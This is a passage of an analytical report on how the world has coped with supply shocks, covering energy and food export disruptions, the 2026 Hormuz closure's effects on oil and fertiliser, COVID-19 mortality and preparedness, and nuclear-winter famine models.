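The outcome refutes the forecasts of collapse, but it tests the 0.5–3% range less exactly, because Bachmann and his co-authors had assumed an immediate stop and a 30% fall in consumption. Germany had months to fill its storage, and the winter was mild.

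European buyers also outbid poorer countries for liquefied gas, and when Pakistan tried to buy ten cargoes in July 2022, it received no offers. Germany replaced its missing gas partly by taking gas that others would have used, which would not work if every country lost its supply at once.

### The food export bans of 2007 and 2008

Governments can also cut off supplies to protect their own people. World grain prices rose in 2007, and India restricted exports of ordinary rice that October. Vietnam, Egypt and others followed, and importers such as the Philippines hurried to buy. The price of Thai rice rose from about $330 a tonne in October 2007 to more than $900 the following April, although the world's rice harvest had been good. Only about 7% of the world's rice is exported, so withholding 1% of the crop from export removes roughly 14% of the trade.

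Many governments impose export bans because they work for the country that imposes them. Suppose the world has 3% less grain than usual, and people eat 2% less for every 10% rise in price. If everyone faces the same price, it has to rise by 15%. If countries with half of the world's consumption shield their people completely, everyone else has to eat 6% less, and the price they face rises by 30%. If every country tries to shield its people, the world price rises even further, and the world still has to eat 3% less.

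Will Martin and Kym Anderson (2012) used the gaps that opened between domestic and world prices to estimate the combined effect of governments insulating their own markets. They attributed about 45% of the rise in the world rice price between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30% of the rise in the wheat price, to this insulation. Their estimates include the effect of importers' tariff cuts, which kept demand up, and depend on assumptions about how buyers and farmers respond to prices. But the rice estimate is believable, because there was no harvest failure that could explain so large a jump.

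The price of rice began to fall in May 2008, when the United States agreed to let Japan sell imported rice from its stockpile to the Philippines. It fell before Japan had shipped any. Much of the shortage had come from fear of shortage, as in Bangladesh in 1974, and a credible promise of supply was enough to reduce it.

### Oil and gas after the closure of Hormuz

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. Before the war, the strait carried a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (Tan, 2026, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*).

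The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries, estimates world oil supply each month. The table draws on these estimates as reported in WorldPorts' *Strait of Hormuz crisis triggering record contraction of global oil inventories*, the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August, and Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). The figures for several months are approximate because they are derived from reported changes.

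| Month in 2026 | World oil supply, million barrels a day | Events |
|---|---|---|
| February | 108 | War begins on the 28th |
| March | 97 | IEA members agree to release emergency stocks |
| April | 95 | |
| May | 95 | |
| June | 99 | Supply recovers during a ceasefire |
| July | 102 | Fighting resumes; the US blockades Iranian ports |
| August | 100 | |
| October | 105 | Supply exceeds demand for the first time since the war began |

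The world lost about 12% of its oil supply within two months, more than in any earlier disruption. Three kinds of adjustment kept the loss from causing immediate physical shortages everywhere.

The first response was to draw on oil stocks, which had grown for a year as production exceeded use. In March the IEA put the world's inventories at more than 8.2 billion barrels, the most since early 2021. Its 32 members must each hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. On 11 March they agreed to release 400 million barrels, the largest of the agency's six releases. That would have covered losses at April's rate for only 31 days, and the oil takes time to pump and ship. Members had released about 164 million barrels by the time of the May report, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*. Including private stocks and oil at sea, global inventories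 fell by 250 million barrels in March and April, or about four million a day.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates meanwhile sent some exports by pipeline to ports outside the strait, and producers elsewhere raised exports to record levels, according to KeyFacts Energy, an industry news service. Later, tankers began to shuttle oil out of the Gulf and transfer it to other ships, often with a naval escort or with their transponders switched off.

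The rest of the gap closed because people used less oil. In the second quarter, demand was five million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, and in the third it was 3.8 million lower. Some of the drop came from substitution, such as driving electric cars, but much of it came from flights that airlines cancelled and plastics that factories did not make.

By October, supply was only 2.9 million barrels a day below its level of a year earlier. The stocks had lasted long enough for new routes to open, unlike those of German industry in early 1945. But the market balanced partly because consumption was still 2.7 million barrels a day lower than a year before. Diesel remained scarce, and governments were still releasing it from emergency stocks. In October the US Energy Information Administration expected Brent crude, the main international benchmark, to average $105 a barrel in the fourth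 quarter, compared with about $69 in 2025.

Official forecasts had been too optimistic. In March the IEA expected world oil supply to grow by 1.1 million barrels a day over the year, but a later report, summarised by Hydrocarbon Engineering, forecast a fall of 4.3 million. In May the IEA predicted a fall in second-quarter demand only half as large as the one that occurred. These forecasts depended on how long a war would last, which no economic model can predict, whereas the German gas forecasts depended on how well firms could adapt.

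On 19 November the IEA put losses since the war began at 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). The emergency release equals a seventh of the lost oil. The gas loss is about three-quarters as large as the 2022 fall in Russian pipeline deliveries to the European Union. Qatar, the Gulf's largest exporter of liquefied gas, can ship it only through the Strait of Hormuz.

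### Is the strait still closed?

Estimates of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz depend on which ships are counted. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported on 3 December that visible traffic had fallen to 6% of its pre-war level, from about 138 ships a day to roughly eight, but this figure leaves out the many ships that hide their positions. A British naval office that monitors shipping described traffic in November as below normal but not stalled, according to Hilotin's *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'* (2026).

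Estimates that try to include hidden ships are much higher and vary widely. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a public tracker, cites one company's estimate of 13.2 million barrels of crude a day in the last week of September and 8.5 million a week later. Another company put oil flows from Gulf countries other than Iran at 81% of their pre-war level that month.

The oil that gets out is expensive to ship. In early October, hiring a very large tanker for the trip from the Gulf to Asia cost a record of nearly $1.4 million a day, and attackers hit nine tankers in one week. The war has not been settled, so the recovery could reverse, as it did in July.

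### Nitrogen, phosphate and sulphur

The Gulf also exports fertiliser and the materials for making it. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) cites estimates that 29% of the world's trade in urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, normally passes through Hormuz, along with 21% of traded ammonia and nearly half of traded sulphur. About 16 million tonnes of fertiliser normally pass through the strait each year, a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade. The world's largest urea plant, in Qatar, stopped supplying the market. Two big Saudi producers sent some cargoes through Red Sea ports, but IENE's *Strait of Hormuz Crisis Triggers Global Fertilizer Supply Shock* (2026) reports that Saudi supply still fell by half.

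Urea prices moved quickly:

- In March, Egyptian urea rose by about 50% in under three weeks, according to Noria Research.
- Through April, world urea prices roughly doubled, and the price of DAP, a phosphate fertiliser, rose by about 35%.
- On 22 May urea traded at $502.50 a tonne, more than 27% lower than a month earlier, Arab News' *Fertilizer costs to climb 30% as shipping disruptions strain global farming* reports.
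- By mid-September urea and ammonia were close to their pre-war prices, but phosphate was still expensive and sulphur scarce, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026). IFPRI is a research institute that studies food policy.

Nitrogen probably recovered sooner because factories in many countries can make it from natural gas or coal and had a reason to make more. Sulphur is mostly a by-product of cleaning oil and gas. Refiners don't process more crude when sulphur becomes expensive, and the supply fell when refineries and gas plants in the Gulf closed. Phosphate producers need sulphuric acid to treat their rock, so the shortage of this cheap by-product held up production of a fertiliser that much of the world's farming relies on. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that this kind of input is the most damaging to lose.

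Export bans made the shortage worse, as they had with rice. In March China halted exports of urea and phosphate until August, which kept five to seven million tonnes of urea off the market, according to RANE's *Assessing the Iran War's Impact on Global Fertilizer Supplies* (2026). Arita, Wang and Glauber, in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, warn that a few such decisions, often made without notice, can move world prices by hundreds of dollars a tonne. They also point to subsidies in importing countries. India's subsidies protect its farmers from high prices, so those farmers keep buying and farmers elsewhere have to cut back more.

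Farmers may not have enough urea even when its price is lower. Urea stayed below its 2022 peak of about $925 a tonne, yet Arab News reports that the price of grain relative to urea fell to its lowest since records began in 1960. If maize sells for $200 a tonne and urea costs $690, a farmer must sell about 3.5 tonnes of maize to buy a tonne of urea. With maize at $320 and urea at its 2022 peak, the farmer would need to sell only 2.9 tonnes. Some of the later fall in urea prices may have happened because farmers had stopped buying.

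### Who bore the cost

In April, the World Bank's *The unequal costs of a global trade disruption* simulated the closure's effects on 80 countries. In the simulation, more than 90% of workers lost real income in 61 of the countries. Cambodia, Vietnam and Ukraine were among the worst affected. In oil exporters such as Norway, Nigeria and Russia, fewer than 20% of workers were worse off.

Effects also varied widely within countries. On average, workers in a country's hardest-hit industry lost about 7.5% of their real income, and the gap between its best- and worst-affected industries was around 30 percentage points. Textiles, farming and plastics did badly. About 14% of the total loss arose because workers could not move quickly to growing industries. These results come from a model run before anyone knew how long the closure would last, so the ranking of winners and losers is more useful than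 the exact figures.

In the simulation, farm prices rose by about 2% outside rich countries and hardly at all within them. A family that spends 60% of its income on food would lose 1.2% of its income to a 2% rise, on top of any lost wages. Actual food prices have risen more, though not only because of the war. FAO's index of world food prices was 132.0 in November, up 5.4% from a year earlier but well below its peak of about 160 in March 2022.

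So far, the closure has raised food prices without causing a worldwide food shortage. It has still hurt people who were already hungry. Relief agencies pay more for fuel and shipping, and their funding for the worst hunger hotspots had already fallen by more than half since 2022.

### The harvests of 2026 and 2027

On 4 December FAO forecast a world cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes for 2026. That is 1.7% less than the year before but slightly more than the 2,974 million tonnes it expects people, animals and industry to use in 2026/27. In November FAO predicted that cereal stocks would grow by 1.8% by the end of the 2027 seasons. Much of the increase is wheat that Russia and Ukraine are struggling to export because of the war between them, so it is a less useful buffer than it looks. Rice production is set to fall for the first time in four seasons, but rice stocks remain very large.

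Good harvests in 2026 are weak evidence that farming can do without Gulf fertiliser, because many farmers had bought theirs before prices rose or planted before they had to decide how much to use. Fertiliser was least affordable between April and June, and FAO expects the world to produce less nitrogen fertiliser in 2026 as a whole. In *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production*, Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues (2026) think African and South Asian countries that depend heavily on the Gulf are most at risk.

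The warnings for 2027 concern both these costs and the weather. FAO reports that expensive fertiliser and fuel are discouraging farmers in several major producing countries from planting more wheat, and that South Africa's maize area could shrink by about 10%. In October, American government forecasters gave an 83% chance of a historically strong El Niño by the end of the year. The data company S&P Global has cut its forecasts for Brazil's maize and soybean crops by six million tonnes each.

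None of these forecasts implies a catastrophic harvest. But the buffers are smaller than they were in February, and El Niño could reduce crops in several regions in the same season. Farmers who use less fertiliser this winter will harvest less in 2027 even if the strait reopens before then.

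## COVID-19: what the records show about coordination under pressure

The COVID-19 pandemic left better records than any other global shock. Death registers, phone data and trade statistics show in detail what people and governments did, at least in richer countries. The virus appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019 and reached nearly every country within months, so governments everywhere needed the same supplies at the same time. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its 2019 level in 2021.

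### Counting the dead

Governments reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021 to the World Health Organization (WHO). That count missed many deaths because the patient was never tested or a doctor recorded another cause. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated excess deaths, putting them at 14.83 million, with a range of 13.2 to 16.6 million.

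For a country with good records, statisticians use deaths from 2015 to 2019 to project how many people would have died each month without the pandemic. In Peru, actual deaths were 97% above the projection. But the projection can be wrong. Their standard method gave an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths for Germany, but the projection looked too low, and using a simpler trend gave 122,000.

Only 100 countries had monthly national figures. For most of the others, the team used data such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of tests that were positive and heart disease rates to predict deaths. The estimate for India, 4.74 million deaths, is almost a third of the world total, but it is based on data from 17 of the country's 36 states and territories and could be anywhere from 3.3 to 6.5 million. The gaps in the data are worst in Africa, which is an important reason why global estimates range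 from 14.8 to 19.8 million, according to *Impact of COVID-19 on mortality in coastal Kenya*. Schumacher, Kyu and colleagues (2024), in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, put the total at about 15.9 million.

According to WHO figures, the pandemic killed 0.06% of humanity in 2020 and 0.13% in 2021. That is more than the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed, but far less than the 1918 pandemic did.

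### Staying at home

Americans began to avoid shops before most of them were ordered to. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone location data to count customers at 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and mid-April 2020.

Fear of the virus made people stay at home and also made officials issue orders, so it is hard to tell how much the orders achieved. Goolsbee and Syverson compared similar businesses in the same local area but under different rules, such as those in Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, which had a stay-at-home order, and those across the river in Davenport and Bettendorf, Iowa, which did not. Businesses on both sides lost most of their customers. Of the overall fall in visits of 60 percentage points, orders accounted for only about seven. A simple comparison of counties before and after an order, which does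 not separate out the effect of fear, suggests that orders cut visits by half.

Other patterns in the data also point to fear. Visits fell further where more people had died, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

This method can't detect effects that cross a border. If the order in Illinois also convinced people in Iowa that the danger was real, the comparison would miss that. The data also cover only shopping in one country during the first weeks of the pandemic. Orders may have mattered more later, when people were tired of staying in. But the evidence is strong that most people did not wait for instructions in those first weeks.

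The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked about 7% of paid days from home in 2019, more than 60% in May 2020 and about 28% in 2023. Firms could replace offices with laptops and video calls within days because the technology already existed.

Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that only about 37% of American jobs can be done entirely from home, and that the share is smaller in poor countries. People at home depended on others who still went out to grow, pack and deliver their food. In April 2020 outbreaks among workers closed several large American meatpacking plants, and at the worst point the country slaughtered about 40% fewer cattle and pigs than usual.

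### Vaccines within a year

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and on 8 December that year a British patient received the first vaccine dose outside a trial. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) note in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* that developing a vaccine usually takes a decade or more. Governments shortened the process by paying companies to build production lines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Scientists also had a head start from years of research on related coronaviruses. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that development, manufacture and first-year delivery cost $79.4 billion.

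Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved differ widely. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), Watson, Barnsley and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to deaths in each of 185 countries, not including China, to estimate how easily the virus was spreading over time. They then ran the model again without vaccines. Using excess deaths, they estimated that 31.4 million people would have died in the first year of vaccination without vaccines, and that vaccines saved 19.8 million of them. Using officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines saved 14.4 million.

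Both figures assume that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed this because nobody can predict how behaviour would have changed, but the assumption is probably wrong. If deaths had more than doubled, people would have stayed at home more, as Americans did in 2020. A rough check also suggests that 19.8 million is too high. Other researchers estimated that the virus killed an average of 3.4 people per 1,000 infections up to September 2021. At that rate, 31.4 million deaths would require about nine billion infections in one year among 6.3 billion people. That is a very large number, even for a model that allows for reinfection, full hospitals and the more severe delta variant.

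At the low end, John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford estimate that vaccines averted 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million (Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*). Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to the direct protection of vaccinated people, so most of the gap must come from different assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus and how many of those would have died, rather than from the vaccines' effect on transmission.

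A third estimate falls between these extremes. Margaux Meslé and colleagues (2024) found that vaccines saved about 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023. That is far below what Watson's model implies for Europe, but if Ioannidis's global estimate of 2.5 million were right, vaccines would have saved fewer than a million lives in the rest of the world. The true global number is probably several million. Even at 2.5 million, the vaccines would have been worth many times what they cost.

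### Late warnings and hoarded masks

Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia in December 2019. Chinese officials reprimanded some who warned colleagues, and did not confirm until 20 January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's emergency committee was divided over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, and WHO declared one on 30 January. Most governments then did little until their own hospitals began to fill. An independent panel requested by WHO's members later called February 2020 a lost month.

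Masks, gowns and gloves ran short almost at once. China had made about half the world's medical masks and now needed them itself. By early March, WHO reported that the price of surgical masks had risen sixfold. Nurses in rich countries reused masks meant for a single patient, and some wore bin bags as gowns. Factories responded quickly, and Chinese mask output rose about twelvefold between the start of February, when many plants were shut, and the end of the month. Stockpiles would have covered the weeks this took, but many governments had let theirs run down after the 2009 influenza pandemic.

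Governments also kept supplies for themselves, as they had with rice in 2007 and 2008. In early March 2020 Germany banned exports of masks, even to Italy, which had Europe's worst outbreak. It relented after the European Union agreed on joint controls on exports to the rest of the world. By late April, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical goods, according to the World Trade Organization.

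### Who got the vaccines

Rich countries ordered most of the early vaccine doses before any company had finished its trials. Poorer countries relied heavily on COVAX, an international scheme that aimed to vaccinate 20% of their people by the end of 2021. Its main supplier was in India, which halted exports that spring as the delta variant overwhelmed its hospitals. Watson and colleagues show how far apart countries were by 8 December 2021:

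| Countries by income | Share of people fully vaccinated | Deaths averted per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 66 |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 37 |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 22 |
| Low | 4% | 3 |

Vaccine supply explains only part of the differences in the last column, because poor countries have younger populations and COVID-19 mostly killed older people. The researchers estimate that reaching the 20% target would have saved about 80,000 more lives in low-income countries, and reaching WHO's 40% target about 200,000 more. These figures depend on the same assumptions as the global total.

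### Closed schools

School closures peaked in April 2020, when they affected about 1.6 billion pupils. Closing schools was a reasonable precaution while nobody knew how the virus affected children, but some governments kept them shut long after it was clear that children were at low risk. Uganda did not fully reopen its schools until January 2022.

Remote lessons were a poor substitute for school for most children, although many offices could manage with remote work. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning and had not made it up by 2022. Poorer children lost more. None of the studies came from low-income countries, where closures were often longer and fewer children could study online. Even in the Netherlands, which had fast internet and closed its schools for only eight weeks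 at first, pupils learned little or nothing at home.

### What predicted a country's losses

The Global Health Security Index, published just before the pandemic, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, yet *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* reports that its COVID-19 death rate was more than twice the world average. WHO estimates of excess deaths narrow the gap but still put the US rate at about one and a half times the average.

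Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared preparedness scores with infection and fatality rates in 177 countries. They first adjusted infection rates for season, altitude, income and other factors that governments can't easily change, and fatality rates for age and health. Neither the preparedness scores nor measures of health care predicted the remaining differences between countries.

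Countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer COVID-19 infections. Countries where more people trusted their government also had fewer, but the difference was smaller. If trust caused these differences, there would have been 40% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, and 13% fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government. One plausible reason is that people are more willing to wear a mask or get a vaccine if they expect others to do the same. Among countries with enough vaccine, those with more trust vaccinated more people.

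Still, these are correlations between countries, and trusting countries also tend to be more equal and less corrupt. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. Trust was not linked to the share of infected people who died, which depended mainly on age.

Defenders of preparedness scores argue that early comparisons were unfair. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found that better-prepared countries counted their cases and deaths more fully. The fuller counts made those countries look worse. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the larger European Union countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021.

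In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected death rates for undercounting and age. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. The correlation between index scores and death rates was close to zero (0.11) before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have lower death rates. But the result disappeared when they used excess deaths from WHO or The Economist. Some of the researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

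Two later studies suggest that the scores partly reflect other advantages. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found the expected link across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but it mostly vanished when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. With so few countries in each group, they could have missed a modest effect. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that higher scores went with fewer deaths outside islands, even after they allowed for income and corruption, but not on islands, which lost only 59 people per 100,000 on average, compared with 193 elsewhere. Of the seven countries and territories where Schumacher and colleagues found fewer deaths than normal over the two years, all but Mongolia are islands, which could close their borders and wait for a vaccine.

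The two sides are closer than they seem. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues found that the part of the index covering effective government, public confidence and inequality best predicted deaths, and that laboratory capacity had almost no link to deaths. Bollyky and colleagues found no such link for effective government or inequality, so it is unclear which of these factors matters most. The safest conclusion is that equipment and plans helped less than their designers expected, and that countries needed people and leaders who would use them.

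### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as the first of its kind and legally binding. The United States had dropped out of the talks and announced that it was leaving WHO. Countries can't join the agreement until WHO's members finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

The annex is meant to settle an old dispute. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies were using such samples to make vaccines the country could not afford. Under the new system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating companies would set aside 20% of the vaccines, tests and medicines they make during a pandemic for WHO to distribute, and would donate at least half of that share.

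Negotiators missed their first deadline for the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). On 22 May 2026, member states gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries and the European Union have proposed rival systems. They disagree on who should hold the data, when a company should owe anything, and whether the annex should contain full standard contracts for companies or only minimum terms. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round narrowed some differences but did not reach consensus. In November, member states again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

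Some critics think the basic bargain is weak. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere, so withholding access gives poor countries little leverage. He also argues that restrictions would slow research. He proposes that governments instead impose the obligations when they approve or buy a product. This would be easier to enforce, but the governments with the most power over manufacturers are mostly rich ones, which put their own people first in 2021.

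### Paying for the next one

WHO and the World Bank have estimated that preparing for pandemics would cost poorer countries and donors $31.1 billion a year. Shahid, Schäferhoff and Brown (2024) concluded in *How feasible is it to mobilize $31 billion a year* that normal growth in aid could not cover the donors' share under any scenario. The World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. The fund sought $10.5 billion but had pledges of $2 billion in 2024, according to a policy paper from T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised the G20.

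Funding has become less secure since then. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, which had paid for disease surveillance in many countries, and cancelled about $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines, the type that was ready first in 2020. Like the players in the collective-risk games, governments have to pay early to prevent a loss that might never come.

Countries have learned some lessons from the pandemic. Amended health regulations, which took effect in September 2025, created a new, higher level of international alarm. But The Independent Panel's *No time to gamble* (2024) had warned that such rules would mean little unless countries paid for and followed them.

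### A much deadlier disease

COVID-19 killed about one in 300 of the people it infected, and most of those who died were old. The COVID-19 Forecasting Team (2022) estimated that before vaccines the disease killed about one in 1,700 of those infected at age 30, one in 100 at 60 and one in five at 90. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that 43% of humanity had caught it by September 2021. If a disease spread as widely and killed 30% of those it infected, 13% of humanity would die, which is enough to count as a global catastrophe.

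People would try much harder to avoid a disease that killed 30% of those it infected, and this could slow its spread. But essential workers would have the same reason to stay at home. A 30-year-old running a water plant, with a 10% chance of catching COVID-19 at work in a given month, would have faced a risk of death of about one in 17,000. With the deadlier disease, the same chance of infection would mean a risk of one in 33. Most essential workers kept working in 2020, but that is weak evidence of what they would do if the risk were 500 times higher.

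Evidence from deadlier diseases is limited. In a 2005 survey in Maryland, nearly half of about 300 public health workers said they would probably not report for duty in an influenza pandemic, though people don't always do what they say they will. The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 in West Africa killed about 40% of known patients and about 8% of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives. Many of their colleagues kept working, sometimes without gloves, while others stayed away and clinics closed. Ebola spreads through direct contact with body fluids, so it mainly threatened people who cared for the sick or buried the dead. We therefore can't tell from the epidemic whether engineers and lorry drivers would go to work during an outbreak of an equally deadly airborne disease.

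The speed of the COVID-19 vaccines does not guarantee that the next vaccine will be ready in time. Scientists already knew which part of a coronavirus to target, whereas there is still no vaccine against HIV after four decades of research. Even in 2020, millions of people died before the first doses were ready.

Good protective equipment would reduce the risk to essential workers. If a reusable respirator blocked 95% of the water-plant worker's exposure, the monthly risk of death would fall from 3% to about 0.15%. That is still high, but more people might accept it, especially if their families were protected too. Such respirators cost tens of dollars each and can be stored for years, but governments would have to buy and distribute them before an outbreak, since in 2020 even paper masks ran out within weeks.

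## Models of catastrophes larger than any on record

No disaster in recorded history has cut harvests on every continent for several years, so researchers use computer models to study the effects of such a disaster. Most of this work concerns *nuclear winter*, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the whole planet. The closest well-documented event, a volcanic eruption in 1815, was much milder.

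### The Tambora eruption of 1815

Tambora, a volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, erupted in April 1815. The eruption itself killed about 10,000 people. Ash then buried fields on Sumbawa and neighbouring Lombok, and hunger and disease killed many more. Estimates of total deaths on the two islands range from about 60,000 to more than 100,000.

Sulphur from the eruption formed a haze high in the atmosphere that dimmed sunlight around the world. The average global temperature fell by only about half a degree, but the summer of 1816 was 2–3°C colder than usual in parts of western and central Europe, and rain ruined much of the grain. Prices roughly doubled in many countries. New England had frosts in June, July and August, and farmers there sold animals they could no longer feed. Harvests failed for three years in Yunnan, in southwest China. Famine and typhus killed tens of thousands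 of people in Ireland.

European governments restricted grain exports, opened soup kitchens and bought grain from Russia and the Baltic ports, where harvests had been better. Many families emigrated. The harvest of 1817 was good enough to bring prices down again. Most of Europe therefore had to get through one very bad year and could import spare grain by ship, whereas in the nuclear-winter models the cold lasts for about a decade.

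### From soot to calories

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known estimate of how many people a nuclear war could starve. Their calculation has four steps:

1. They take war scenarios from earlier studies, which estimate how much soot the burning cities would send into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather.
2. A climate model spreads the soot around the world and calculates the changes in sunlight, temperature and rain.
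3. A crop model uses this weather to grow maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat on today's farmland, and another model estimates fish catches.
4. The researchers convert the results into calories for each country, and assume that all other crops decline as much as the four they modelled.

Soot has such a large effect because it is dark. Sunlight heats it, and the warmed air carries it higher, where no rain falls to wash it out. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 rose this way, which supports that part of the model. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the smallest war scenario has 250 times as much.

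| Soot, million tonnes | Nuclear weapons used | People the explosions kill | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, each with more or larger weapons than the one before. The last row represents a war of the United States and its allies against Russia. With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and crops produce 7% fewer calories over the first five years, already a larger shortfall than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cools by almost 15°C, and crop calories fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

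The last column counts the people left without a ration after Xia and colleagues allotted a survival ration of 1,911 calories a day to as many people as possible. A country that grows enough for 955 calories per person could keep half its people alive this way, but everyone would starve if it shared the food equally. The figures use the 2010 population of the countries in the study, which was 6.7 billion, so all but the smallest scenario would pass the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe.

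### How much depends on trade and diet

The counts in the table are for a scenario in which all international food trade stops, people eat half of the grain they normally feed to animals, and all stored food runs out by the end of the first year. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports Xia's own caution that the study makes many simplifying assumptions about how the food system would respond.

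The trade assumption matters most in the small wars. By the same method, ending food trade in 2010, with normal harvests and no war, would have left about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food to survive. That is more than in the smallest war scenario, in which people also eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. The hunger in that scenario therefore comes from the loss of trade, and the world would still grow enough food for everyone.

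Even in a much larger war, with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and divided the food equally between countries. Without trade, the same war would leave 2.5 billion people with no food. In the largest war, ending all household waste would save only about 260 million of the 5.3 billion.

Assuming that trade would end is pessimistic but plausible, since governments banned exports in 2007 over far smaller shortages. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, damage from ultraviolet light and shortages of irrigation water, fuel and fertiliser, all of which would increase losses. It also leaves out adaptation by farmers, which would reduce them. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025) tested one such adaptation for maize. They found that the worst war would cut world production by about 80%, and that planting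 varieties suited to short, cool seasons would raise output by about 10% compared with not adapting.

Smoke would also destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light would reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) modelled the resulting sunburn and skin cancer and found that they would do much less harm than the explosions and the famine.

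### Would the soot rise?

All these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which scientists dispute. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fire after a single explosion and scaled the result up to a war with 100 weapons. They estimated that the fires would produce 3.7 million tonnes of soot but that only about 0.2 million would reach the stratosphere, too little to cool the climate much. Alan Robock (one of Xia's co-authors) and others replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little to burn. A dense city might produce a *firestorm*, in which many fires merge and send up a single powerful column of hot air.

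The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee found that researchers know little about what would burn in a modern city, how rubble burns, how much of the smoke would be black soot, how high it would rise or how much rain would remove. The committee did no modelling and did not settle the dispute. It also noted that some earlier studies assumed countries would fire their entire arsenals, when about half is more likely. Its scenario for a large war uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. At the launch, committee members urged researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on the extremes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

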